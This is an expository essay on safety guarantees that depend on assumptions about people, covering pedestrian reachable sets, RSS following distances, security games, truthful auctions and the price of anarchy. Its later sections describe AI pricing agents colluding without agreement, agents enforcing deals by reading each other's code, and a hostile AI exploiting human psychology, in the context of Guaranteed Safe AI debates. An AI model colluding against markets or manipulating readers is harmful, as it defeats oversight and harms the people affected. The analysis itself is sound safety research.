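*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) assumes by default that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s and accelerate by no more than 1 m/s². Someone standing still can therefore be at most 0.5 m away after one second and 2 m away after two. They could have reached top speed by then, so after three seconds they can be at most 4 m away. The reachable set is a disk whose area grows from less than 1 square meter after one second to about 13 after two and 50 after three.

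Cars have much larger sets. With a limit of 8 m/s², a car traveling at 20 m/s could be anywhere within 4 m of a point 20 m ahead after one second. After three seconds, it could be anywhere within 36 m of a point 60 m ahead, which would include the sidewalk and some front gardens. Koschi and Althoff therefore add limits based on traffic law. They assume, for example, that cars stay on the road, don't reverse and exceed the speed limit by at most 20%. Each limit gives its own set, and a car that respects them all must be where the sets overlap. Adding a limit shrinks the overlap, and the proof still holds as long as drivers obey the limit.

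The proof also has to cover people the sensors can't detect. At each edge of the visible area where someone relevant could emerge, the program places an imaginary "phantom" road user and computes a reachable set for it too. In four test drives near Munich, it made predictions for 211,863 phantoms and 163,715 detected road users.

In earlier work, the recorded paths of 400 pedestrians always stayed inside their predicted sets, but 400 successes only support a failure rate below about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. In the later Munich drives, the program had to raise its assumed speed limit for 5.8% of the 15,650 pedestrians and its assumed acceleration limit for 6.9%. For 31% of cyclists, it had to drop the assumption that they keep to the mapped lanes. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors and incomplete maps, so people may have broken the limits much less often than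 the program recorded. But a cyclist whose lane is missing from the map can still be hit, so a guarantee has to cover map errors as well as cyclists' errors.

### How fast do people walk up to a machine?

Factories have used bounds of this kind for years. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, covers how far a safeguard such as a light curtain must be from a dangerous machine. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

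S = K × T + D + Z.

S is the separation distance, K is how fast a person or a hand approaches, and T is how long the whole system takes to respond. D (D_DS in the standard) allows for how far someone can reach before the device detects them, and Z is any extra distance added for other sources of error.

K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for an arm. If the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a walking person covers 0.8 m, so the safeguard must be at least 0.8 m plus D and Z away. For a reaching hand, the designer first calculates the distance using 2 m/s. If the result is more than 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate using 1.6 m/s, but the distance must still be at least 0.5 m. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and D and Z both zero, 2 m/s gives 0.6 m and 1.6 m/s gives 0.48 m, so the designer uses the 0.5 m minimum.

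These speeds are conventions, since most adults can move faster than 1.6 m/s. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* describes the values in the previous edition as proven in practice, but says the edition did not account for running, jumping or falling. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction. If the machine is moving, the distance must also include how far it travels before stopping.

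### The distance to the car in front

On a highway, cars are too fast and too close together for a driver to allow for everything the others could physically do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An automated car that follows these rules should never cause a crash, though others may still crash into it, because a car boxed in on a busy highway cannot rule that out. RSS formalizes the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they might do.

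The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a proof because testing would take too long. They calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also reject simulators, because a simulator that is accurate about accidents for one way of driving may fail for another. The new way may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator leaves out, an objection that resembles the Lucas critique.

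The best-known rule in RSS is the minimum distance to a car ahead that is traveling in the same direction:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The terms are these:

- v is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance, and w is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car guarantees once it has responded.
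- B is the hardest braking that the front car is assumed to be capable of.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Before the rear car brakes, it covers 26 m and speeds up to 27 m/s. It needs another 91 m to stop, for a total of 117 m. The front car stops in 39 m, so the gap must be at least about 78 m.

The proof covers a drive of any length. The rear car can drive freely while the gap is large enough. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within one response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't hit the front car in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover that RSS prevents collisions in this direction of travel.

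The proof uses only one fact about the other driver, B, and the rear car can't measure it. The table shows how the required gap depends on B.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 55 m |
| 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| 10 m/s² | 86 m |
| Stops instantly | 117 m |

If the rear car follows 78 m behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at about 8 m/s in the worst case. A front car that runs into a stationary truck stops more abruptly still, and only the 117 m gap prevents a collision then. But if every car kept 117 m, a lane would carry about 740 cars an hour at this speed instead of 1,090 (assuming cars 4.5 m long). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this tradeoff and want regulators to choose the assumed values.

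Better brakes on the rear car can reduce the required gap more than a better theory of drivers would. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would fall from 78 m to about 33 m, with the same assumption about the driver in front. Engineers can test the rear car's brakes on a track as often as they like.

### When nothing is safe

In a crowd, bounds on movement quickly become useless. At a density of 0.2 people per square meter, which reduced robots' performance in the crowd experiments described earlier, each person has an average of 5 square meters. Under Koschi and Althoff's limits, the reachable set of someone standing still covers that area after about 1.6 seconds and ten times as much after three. A robot that plans three seconds ahead and avoids everyone's reachable set will find almost nowhere to go. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior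 Modes* (2023) describes how even a single pedestrian on a zebra crossing can have a reachable set that, computed in the usual way, prevents two approaching automated cars from proceeding.

Wide bounds only partly explain why robots freeze. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, concluded that uncertainty about individual people has little to do with it. A robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's exact path, for example if four people walk toward it side by side down a corridor and it doesn't expect them to make room. People usually do make room out of good manners, but limits on speed and acceleration don't imply that they will.

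To move among people, a robot therefore needs to assume something about their behavior, not just their physical limits. Researchers have tried assuming that people obey the law, that they behave normally until seen doing otherwise, or that they behave like people recorded in the past.

### Assume the law and keep a way out

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for what they call legal safety. An automated car must never cause an accident, whatever the others do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how a car can check this many times a second:

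1. A planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes reachable sets that contain every lawful movement by the others, and finds the last moment on the path from which the car can still escape.
3. From that moment it adds an emergency maneuver that ends somewhere the car can safely stay, such as at a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If the path up to that moment and the emergency maneuver both avoid the sets, the car may follow them. Otherwise it continues on the last path that passed, including its emergency maneuver.

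This largely avoids the problem of sets that grow with time, because the car has to prove only that the next stretch of its path is safe and that it can stop afterward. Koschi and Althoff tested a similar check in a parking lot on a real BMW driving at 2 m/s. The car stopped for a pedestrian in its way, then continued after the pedestrian moved on.

Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that didn't account for other road users, which is strong evidence that the verifier works. The test is weaker evidence of how traffic would respond to such a car, because people in a recording can't react when the car suddenly brakes.

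The guarantee depends on others obeying the rules. Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, since they may not. Their own guarantee has the same weakness, although it states the rules precisely enough for an authority to check and relaxes a rule for anyone who has visibly broken it. They consider it an advantage that they could show after a collision that someone else had broken a traffic rule, which would help the manufacturer in court but would not protect a child who ran into the road.

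### Widen the bounds when someone acts oddly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a prediction and let the robot doubt it. Their robot, a small drone, expects a person to walk fairly directly to a known destination. The probability that the person takes action u is proportional to

exp(β Q(u)),

where Q(u) is higher for actions that suit the assumed goal. If β is large, the drone expects the person to take almost exactly the best route. If β is zero, it treats every direction as equally likely. Economists and psychologists usually interpret β as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far the drone can trust its own model. The drone updates its estimate of β after every step the person takes.

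A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast this works. Suppose the drone is 90% sure that its model is good. A good model gives a sidestep a probability of 0.1, and a bad one gives it 0.8. After one sidestep, the drone's confidence falls to

(0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 53%,

and after a second it falls to 12%. The drone then spreads its predictions over more of the room and leaves more space.

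Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. In one setup, people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model. The drone that updated its confidence generally stayed farther from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating made little difference.

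The method rejects a path if the estimated probability of a collision is above 1%, but this estimate can be too low. To save time, the drone uses the highest probability at any single moment on the path. If that probability is 1% at each of ten moments, the chance of a collision somewhere along the path could be as high as 10%, and the drone would still accept the path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that constant replanning reduces the danger. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the drone. Most importantly, odd behavior has to show early enough for the drone to adjust its predictions, which can't happen if someone walks normally until the last step.

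Later work has combined this idea with reachable sets. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a neural network's forecast of a human-driven car to bound the driver's possible actions, and widens those bounds when the forecast performs poorly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialized hardware to speed up the calculation. Koschi and Althoff's program makes a simpler adjustment: if it measures a pedestrian moving at 3 m/s, it raises the maximum speed it assumes for that pedestrian from 2 to 3.5 m/s.

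### Take the bounds from recordings

Developers can also derive bounds from data. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into an interval with guaranteed coverage, works for positions as well as grades. Suppose an engineer has 999 recorded walks that the model didn't train on, and notes the largest error in predicted position during each. If the 990th smallest of these errors is 0.8 m, the next pedestrian will stay within 0.8 m of the predicted path with probability at least 99%. A circle of that radius covers about 2 square meters, compared with 50 for the reachable set after three seconds.

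The smaller circle gives a weaker guarantee. With ten pedestrians around the robot, the engineer can guarantee only a 90% probability that all of them stay inside their circles, unless the prediction errors are known to be independent or the circles are larger. The method also requires that the new walks come from the same circumstances as the recorded ones.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* groups recorded walks by type of behavior and computes a reachable set from the movements in the group that matches what the pedestrian is doing now. These sets are tighter than the usual ones, but their guarantee holds only if the recorded movements are representative of that group and the noise in the data stays within an assumed limit.

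### What counts as foreseeable?

For each of these methods, someone has to decide which behavior a car may ignore. IEEE 2846, a standard from an international engineering association, covers this decision for automated cars. Slides that IEEE (2022) published shortly before the standard note that human drivers make the same decision all the time, since they don't usually expect everyone on the sidewalk to jump into the road. The slides define behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

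The standard lists what a developer must make assumptions about in each of several common situations. When the vehicle is following another car, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that car can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to react. The standard also covers people who break the rules, such as pedestrians who cross against the light.

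Choosing the numbers is harder. The same slides summarize pedestrian studies in which speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection. A car that takes half a second to respond would have to allow for 0.75 m of movement at the lower speed and 6.2 m at the higher one. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to derive such limits for several driving situations. IEEE published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, in 2024 on how to choose values and update them as a situation develops, and amended the standard in 2025. The IEEE working group states that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

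Regulators had set very few such limits when the standard was written. The slides cite two. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 86 m gap in the RSS example. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, classifies any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency maneuver. The slides present both as definitions of what is reasonably foreseeable, but only the German rule clearly is one, because the UN rule limits how hard the automated car itself may brake in normal driving.

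Whether behavior is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on how often it occurs, so a safety proof that relies on this assumption holds only with some probability. Suppose front cars brake harder than the assumed limit once in ten million encounters, and a large fleet has a billion encounters a year. The assumption then fails about 100 times a year. Few of those failures would end in a crash, since the rear car would also have to be at the minimum distance and react as slowly as the formula allows. But the number of crashes depends on how often these conditions coincide, and the RSS proof was designed to avoid the need for that estimate.

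### People who know the car will stop

Unlike a forecast, a limit on how far a person can move stays true when people change their habits. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a car once in every 1,000 passes, then learn that automated cars always stop and start doing it once in every ten. A guarantee based on reachable sets still holds, but the car has to stop 100 times as often.

The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball analyzed this situation in 2018 as a game between pedestrians and cars. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers partly because they can't be sure the driver will stop. They can be sure that a cautious automated car will stop, so in his model they cross whenever they like, and the cars become slow in cities. He predicted this from incentives, not from observing real streets, and pedestrians may keep some of their old caution. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar change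 among drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worried instead that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

The assumptions that made the bounds practical are more vulnerable. Drivers who know that an automated car always restores its distance have a reason to cut into the 78 m gap. RSS prohibits cutting in recklessly, and a driver who does so is to blame for any resulting crash. If more drivers cut in recklessly, the car can be involved in more crashes while the claim that it never causes one remains true. Jaywalking weakens a guarantee of legal safety in the same way, unless the verifier already includes it among pedestrians' possible actions.

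Bounds taken from recordings can become false, for example if people pass more closely in front of automated cars than they did in front of the human-driven cars in the data. The developer would have to record again once people were used to the cars, and after every software change that people could notice.

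## What guarantees does game theory give against any human choice?

Game theory offers another way to avoid forecasting people's choices. It applies where limits on speed and braking don't help, such as to what someone will bid in an auction or which gate a thief will try. A game lists the players, the actions open to each, and what every combination of actions is worth to each player. Some theorems hold whichever of the listed actions players choose, while others hold only if players follow their own interest, or at least learn from experience.

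### One guard and two targets

A minimax strategy limits the expected loss whatever the opponent does. Suppose one guard protects two targets and stops any attack on the one where they are standing. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 at the first target and 1 at the second. If the guard always stands at the first, an attacker can attack the second, for a loss of 1. If the guard stands at the first with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q) from an attack on the first target and q from an attack on the second. The two are equal when q = 0.75, and the expected loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses. Any other q gives a higher expected loss at one of the targets.

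The attacker may be brilliant or foolish and may even know that q is 0.75. But the list of actions has to be complete. An attacker who sees where the guard is standing before choosing a target causes an expected loss of

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5,

and so does an attacker who strikes both targets at once. The losses have to be right too. If the second target is really worth 2, attacking it costs 1.5 on average. The guarantee also covers only the average, since one attack in four on the first target succeeds and costs the full 3.

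Computers can check such a guarantee easily, because a random mix of actions can't do more damage than the most damaging action in it. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) does this for a trading card game. An untrusted program proposes a strategy, and the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically, confirms that the guarantee holds against each individual response. The arithmetic is exact, but Lean can't check the win rates, which are supplied as data.

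### Attackers who make mistakes

Security agencies have used this kind of randomization. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a system called ARMOR has randomized checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. Similar systems schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. These systems rely on Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker observes them before choosing a target.

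These games usually allow the attacker's gains to differ from the defender's losses, which gives the defender a reason to try to predict the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from the first target and 2 from the second, while the defender still loses 3 and 1. If the guard covers the first target with probability 0.35 and the second otherwise, the attacker expects to gain 0.65 from attacking the first and 0.70 from attacking the second. A perfectly rational attacker picks the second, and the defender loses only 0.35 on average. However, the attacker's expected gains differ by only 0.05, so a small mistake could lead the attacker to pick the first target, and the defender would then lose 1.95 on average.

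Many designers therefore assume "quantal response", in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of choosing a target is proportional to exp(λU), where U is the attacker's expected gain. This is the formula the drone used to predict people's steps, with λ in place of β. The table shows the defender's expected loss in the invented example, with λ = 5 for the attacker who makes mistakes.

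| Probability of guarding the first target | Perfect attacker | Attacker who makes mistakes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Covering the first target half the time does better than minimax against both kinds of attacker, but its worst case is twice as bad. In laboratory experiments, defenders got better results when they used models of imperfect attackers. That is a good reason to use such models at an airport, though volunteers may err differently from terrorists. A proof that used one would again depend on predicting behavior, because someone would have to justify λ. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a compromise called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best choice, without modeling the attacker's mistakes.

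Defenders make mistakes too. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies quantal response to the defender and finds that a more error-prone defender chooses the best investments less often and loses more when attacked.

### An auction where honesty is best

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy, meaning no other bid does better, whatever the other bidders do.

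To prove it, let v be the item's value to a bidder and m the highest bid by anyone else:

- If m is below v, the truthful bidder wins and gains v − m. Any other winning bid gives the same gain, because the price is still m, and a losing bid gives nothing.
- If m is above v, the truthful bidder loses the auction and gains nothing. Any bid high enough to win would cost more than the item is worth.
- If m equals v, the gain is zero either way.

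This supports two guarantees of different strength. A truthful bidder never pays more than v, even if everyone else bids at random. The second guarantee, that the item goes to whoever values it most, requires all the bidders to be truthful. If Ann values a painting at 10 and bids 10, and Bob values it at 9 but bids 11, Bob gets it for 10. The first guarantee still holds for Ann, who pays nothing, but the second fails because Bob values the painting less than she does.

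Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016) explain in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* how they translated this theorem for the proof assistant Isabelle. A standard textbook-style proof states without justification that only one situation matters and leaves half of the argument to symmetry. The formal version had to spell out four cases and took 404 lines, including definitions. They also describe earlier work in which a model checker proved truthfulness for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. That work reduced each bid to "above", "equal to" or "below" the bidder's value, a simplification that people had to prove sound by hand.

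*Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for more complicated rules. It compares two runs of the same program, one in which a participant tells the truth and one in which the participant reports anything at all. The rules are truthful if the participant's payoff in the first run is at least as high as in the second. Software proved most of this automatically, and people proved the remaining handful of steps. The paper gave the first formal proof of truthfulness for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several goods.

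Their main example has a weaker property: honesty is best on average when the other participants' values come from a known distribution. Proving this requires a probabilistic model of people.

### Cheaper proofs

Language models have made such proofs much easier to write. Garg (2026) reports in *EconCSLib* that AI agents translated 20 papers on economics and computation into Lean, including classic work on auctions and matching. Garg wrote none of the repository's almost one million lines of code. The agents found unstated assumptions and some true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal errors.

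Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim. Garg found that most errors arose in this translation, for example when an agent assumed something it was supposed to prove. Another AI judges the translations, and it may make the same mistakes. People have so far checked few of the translations.

The program that people use can also differ from what the theorem covers. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) uses Lean to check a matching procedure, but the formal definitions can't run on a computer, so a separate Python version runs the procedure. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) closes this gap by using Isabelle to generate the auction program from a verified definition.

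### People who misreport anyway

People may misreport their preferences even when it is proven that they can't gain by doing so. Graduate programs in psychology in Israel match applicants to places using a procedure in which no applicant can benefit from an untruthful ranking, and the organizers told applicants this in many ways. Some programs offer the same place with or without funding, and the funding is prestigious and has no conditions. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a program. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

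The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because researchers can't detect an applicant who hides which university they prefer. Some applicants lost funding by misreporting. Applicants whom no program found acceptable were twice as likely to misreport, so many of the mistakes were harmless, but nothing guaranteed that they would be.

Hassidim and colleagues think that most of these applicants misunderstood the rules. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues instead that students misreport deliberately because they dislike losses. Someone who would be very disappointed to miss a funded place may prefer not to ask for one. If so, the proof's description of what applicants want is wrong, and explaining the rules more clearly won't help.

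Distrust is another possible reason. Barthe and colleagues cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, few of whom trusted officials' advice to list schools in their true order of preference. Barthe and colleagues suggest giving participants a formal proof that their own computers can check. This would help parents who trust the proof checker more than the officials, but there may not be many of them.

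### Rules that make honesty obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why some truthful rules are harder to follow than others. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where it and any other strategy diverge, the other strategy's best possible result is no better than its own worst.

A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. If an item is worth $10 to you, bidding $11 might win it for $5, while bidding $10 might win nothing. To see that the extra dollar never helps, you have to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids. An ascending clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, passes the test. If you quit at $8, you get nothing, and staying in until $10 can't leave you worse off than that.

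Li tested this on 144 people in groups of four. He also had them divide cash prizes in an order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists or by taking turns to pick. Standard theory predicts the same results from both versions of each game.

| Measure of error | Honesty is best but not obviously | Honesty is obviously best |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
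| Average error in auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

The improvement is large, but a 7% failure rate is still remarkable for a game in which players only had to take the most valuable prize left on the screen.

Obviousness may explain only part of the difference. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the result. This display left the rules unchanged but removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid and clock auctions. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) studied ways of rationing a good and found that an obviously truthful mechanism did not improve performance, while giving people feedback before they finalized their reports helped greatly.

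Obvious rules are also not always available. *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018) notes that none exist for stable two-sided matching, such as matching doctors to hospitals. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) reports that none can maximize total value when bidders want several goods and value each one separately.

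Replacing people with AI bidders does not clearly solve the problem. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that the differences between auction formats seen with human bidders also appear with language models. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) finds that simple interfaces likewise steer how language models bid.

### How much can selfish choices cost?

In many situations, no strategy is dominant. For example, the best route to work depends on where everyone else drives. In these situations, game theorists study equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a planner could arrange.

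Suppose 100 drivers commute to the same place. The highway always takes 60 minutes, and a shorter road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. The shorter road is never slower than the highway, so everyone takes it and the trip takes 60 minutes. A planner who sent half the drivers on each road would cut the average to 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The ratio of the two averages, 60/45 = 4/3, is called the price of anarchy. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2000 that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the traffic, as Roughgarden recounts in a 2016 lecture.

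The proof has two steps. Let C be the total travel time in equilibrium and B the total under the best plan. First, no driver would gain by switching alone to their route in the best plan. So C is no more than the sum of the times they would have if each switched alone. Second, for linear delays, that sum is at most B + C/4. Together these give

C ≤ B + C/4, and therefore C ≤ (4/3)B.

Only the first step makes an assumption about people. It assumes equilibrium, which is a strong assumption because drivers may never reach it. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that such proofs also work for players who only learn. Over many days, each driver just has to do about as well as they would have by sticking to the best single route, and simple learning rules achieve this. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives the corresponding limit as 2.5 when each driver is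 a noticeable share of the traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) applies the same argument to repeated auctions.

These theorems assume far less about people than a traffic forecast does, but they guarantee less than a safety specification usually needs. They bound the average travel time, so an ambulance could still take much longer. The bound also depends on how delays grow with traffic. If the shorter road takes 60p^10 minutes, where p is the share of drivers using it, selfish drivers still take 60 minutes, but the best plan averages only 17, a ratio of about 3.5. The basic result for learners also assumes that the game stays the same while they learn. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) notes that the auction version holds the players and their values fixed, and extends it to values that change randomly each round.

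### Moves that the game leaves out

All of these guarantees can fail if players can take an action that isn't in the game. Li notes in a footnote that his theory assumes players can't send each other money afterwards or throw a brick through someone's window. When such moves are possible, players often no longer have a dominant strategy.

Suppose Ann values a painting at 10, Bob values it at 9, and nobody else bids. If both bid truthfully, Ann pays 9 and gains 1. If she instead paid Bob 4 to stay home, she would win at a price of zero and gain 6, Bob would gain 4, and the seller would get nothing. The proof that honest bidding is best in the auction remains correct, but it doesn't cover bribes made outside the auction. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) shows that if honesty is obviously best, no group can lie together in a way that benefits every member. But if members can pay each other,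 one who gains can compensate one who doesn't.

Resale causes a similar problem. If Bob can sell the painting to a collector for 12, his bid should depend on that price as well as on how much he likes the painting. A guarantee that the painting goes to whoever likes it most would then fail.

On March 12, 2020, auctions failed at MakerDAO, a lending system run by programs on the Ethereum network. Borrowers deposited ether as collateral and received a digital currency called DAI. When the price of ether collapsed, the programs auctioned the collateral of thousands of borrowers to the highest bidder. Competing bots usually kept auction prices close to market value, but the network was so congested that many bids never arrived.

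An analysis quoted by ForkLog found that bids of zero won 1,462 of the 3,994 auctions (36.6%), at a cost of $8.32 million. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* explains that the winners paid high network fees to get their bids through. Some borrowers lost all their collateral, and The Block's *MKR auctions conclude* reports that MakerDAO had to sell new tokens to cover $4.5 million of bad debt.

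A proof that the program gives the collateral to the highest bid it receives would have held throughout the day, but a proof that competition keeps the price up would have failed if its model assumed that every bid arrives. If the model allows for bids that don't arrive, a verifier quickly finds the counterexample, an auction with a single bid of zero. A minimum price rules this out, but the collateral may then stay unsold while its value falls. According to ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit*, MakerDAO later switched to Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. A lone bidder can then get the collateral cheaply only by waiting, which gives other bidders time to get their bids through.

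### AI agents as players

AI agents make it harder to list every move, because they can find ways to cooperate that nobody programmed. Pricing software is the best-studied case. In a US case about posters sold on Amazon, the sellers had agreed on prices and then written code to enforce the agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that even without an agreement, firms whose software learns by trial and error can settle permanently on prices above the competitive level, and it gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites experiments in which language models running simulated firms divided up markets without communicating directly.

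Such behavior also undermines the guarantees for players who learn. A seller who keeps prices high would have earned more by undercutting its rivals' actual prices every day, so it doesn't meet the condition in Roughgarden's theorem. The seller may still be right not to undercut, because its rivals would have responded.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion weakens when one agent is less patient than another, because the less patient agent has more to gain from cutting its price now. A safety proof that relied on this result would have to include an assumption about how patient every agent in the market is, and owners can change an agent's patience with an update.

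Software agents, unlike people, can also show each other their code and base their choices on it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a theory, checked in Lean, of games between agents that see all or part of each other's code. If each agent can verify that the other will keep a promise, they can cooperate without a contract or a court. Two bidders could enforce a deal like Ann and Bob's in the same way, so a proof about the auction would have to include reading each other's code among the possible moves.

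## What can be guaranteed about an AI that talks to people?

Game theory's guarantees cover only the moves in the game, and nobody can list everything a person might do after reading a message. A proof about a chatbot's effects still needs some such list. If A(m) is the set of things a person might do after reading message m, then m is provably safe if everything in A(m) meets the safety specification.

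Suppose A(m), the set of actions a person might take after receiving message m, contains everything a person is physically able to do. Someone can read a bread recipe and then set fire to the kitchen, so the recipe fails the safety test. Every other message fails for the same reason, and so does silence. If an engineer limits A(m) to what readers of recipes normally do, the recipe passes, but the engineer must then justify leaving out the fire.

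The specification could instead require only that a message never cause harm that silence would have avoided. A recipe, for example, would not be blamed for a fire that would have happened anyway. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the verifier would need to know what the same person would have done without the message, which takes a more detailed model of people. In the warehouse, the human body limited what people could do, but no comparable law limits how far a paragraph can change someone's mind.

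### A request for a bound on psychology

Nora Ammann's 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (generating programs from specifications), strongly expected the approach to fail to prevent such exploitation. The commenter asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if such systems were used only for tasks whose solutions a verifier can check.

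Another commenter proposed that people are psychologically safe from any attack that contains fewer than N bits of information, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Each person could then use the AI only a limited number of times. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for N, and that it should depend on time, because receiving 1,000 hostile bits in a minute is more dangerous than receiving them over a year. Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so the physical environment would need separate proofs.

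The proposal sets the right kind of limit, since software can count bits as easily as a robot can measure a clearance of 1 m. But the claim that people are safe below N bits is a claim about psychology, and the proposal included no evidence for it.

The specification is just as hard to write. A commenter on the forum post *Provably Safe AI* imagines receiving an extremely convincing but wrong message from a hostile AI, and asks how to define whether a person has been "subverted" without referring to that person's goals. A specification that forbids changing what people want to do would stop a fraudster from talking someone into a bad investment, but it would also stop a doctor from talking a patient out of smoking.

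### What persuasion experiments measure

Chatbots have out-persuaded human opponents in some controlled debates. Experiments of this kind usually report an average change in people's opinions.

Experiments can refute an assumed bound on persuasion. If a safety proof assumes that no conversation shifts anyone's opinion by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale, and an experiment finds an average shift of 5, the assumption is false for at least one person. An engineer can't justify a bound by pointing out that people have coped with human persuaders for centuries, because a chatbot may be more persuasive than the people they are used to.

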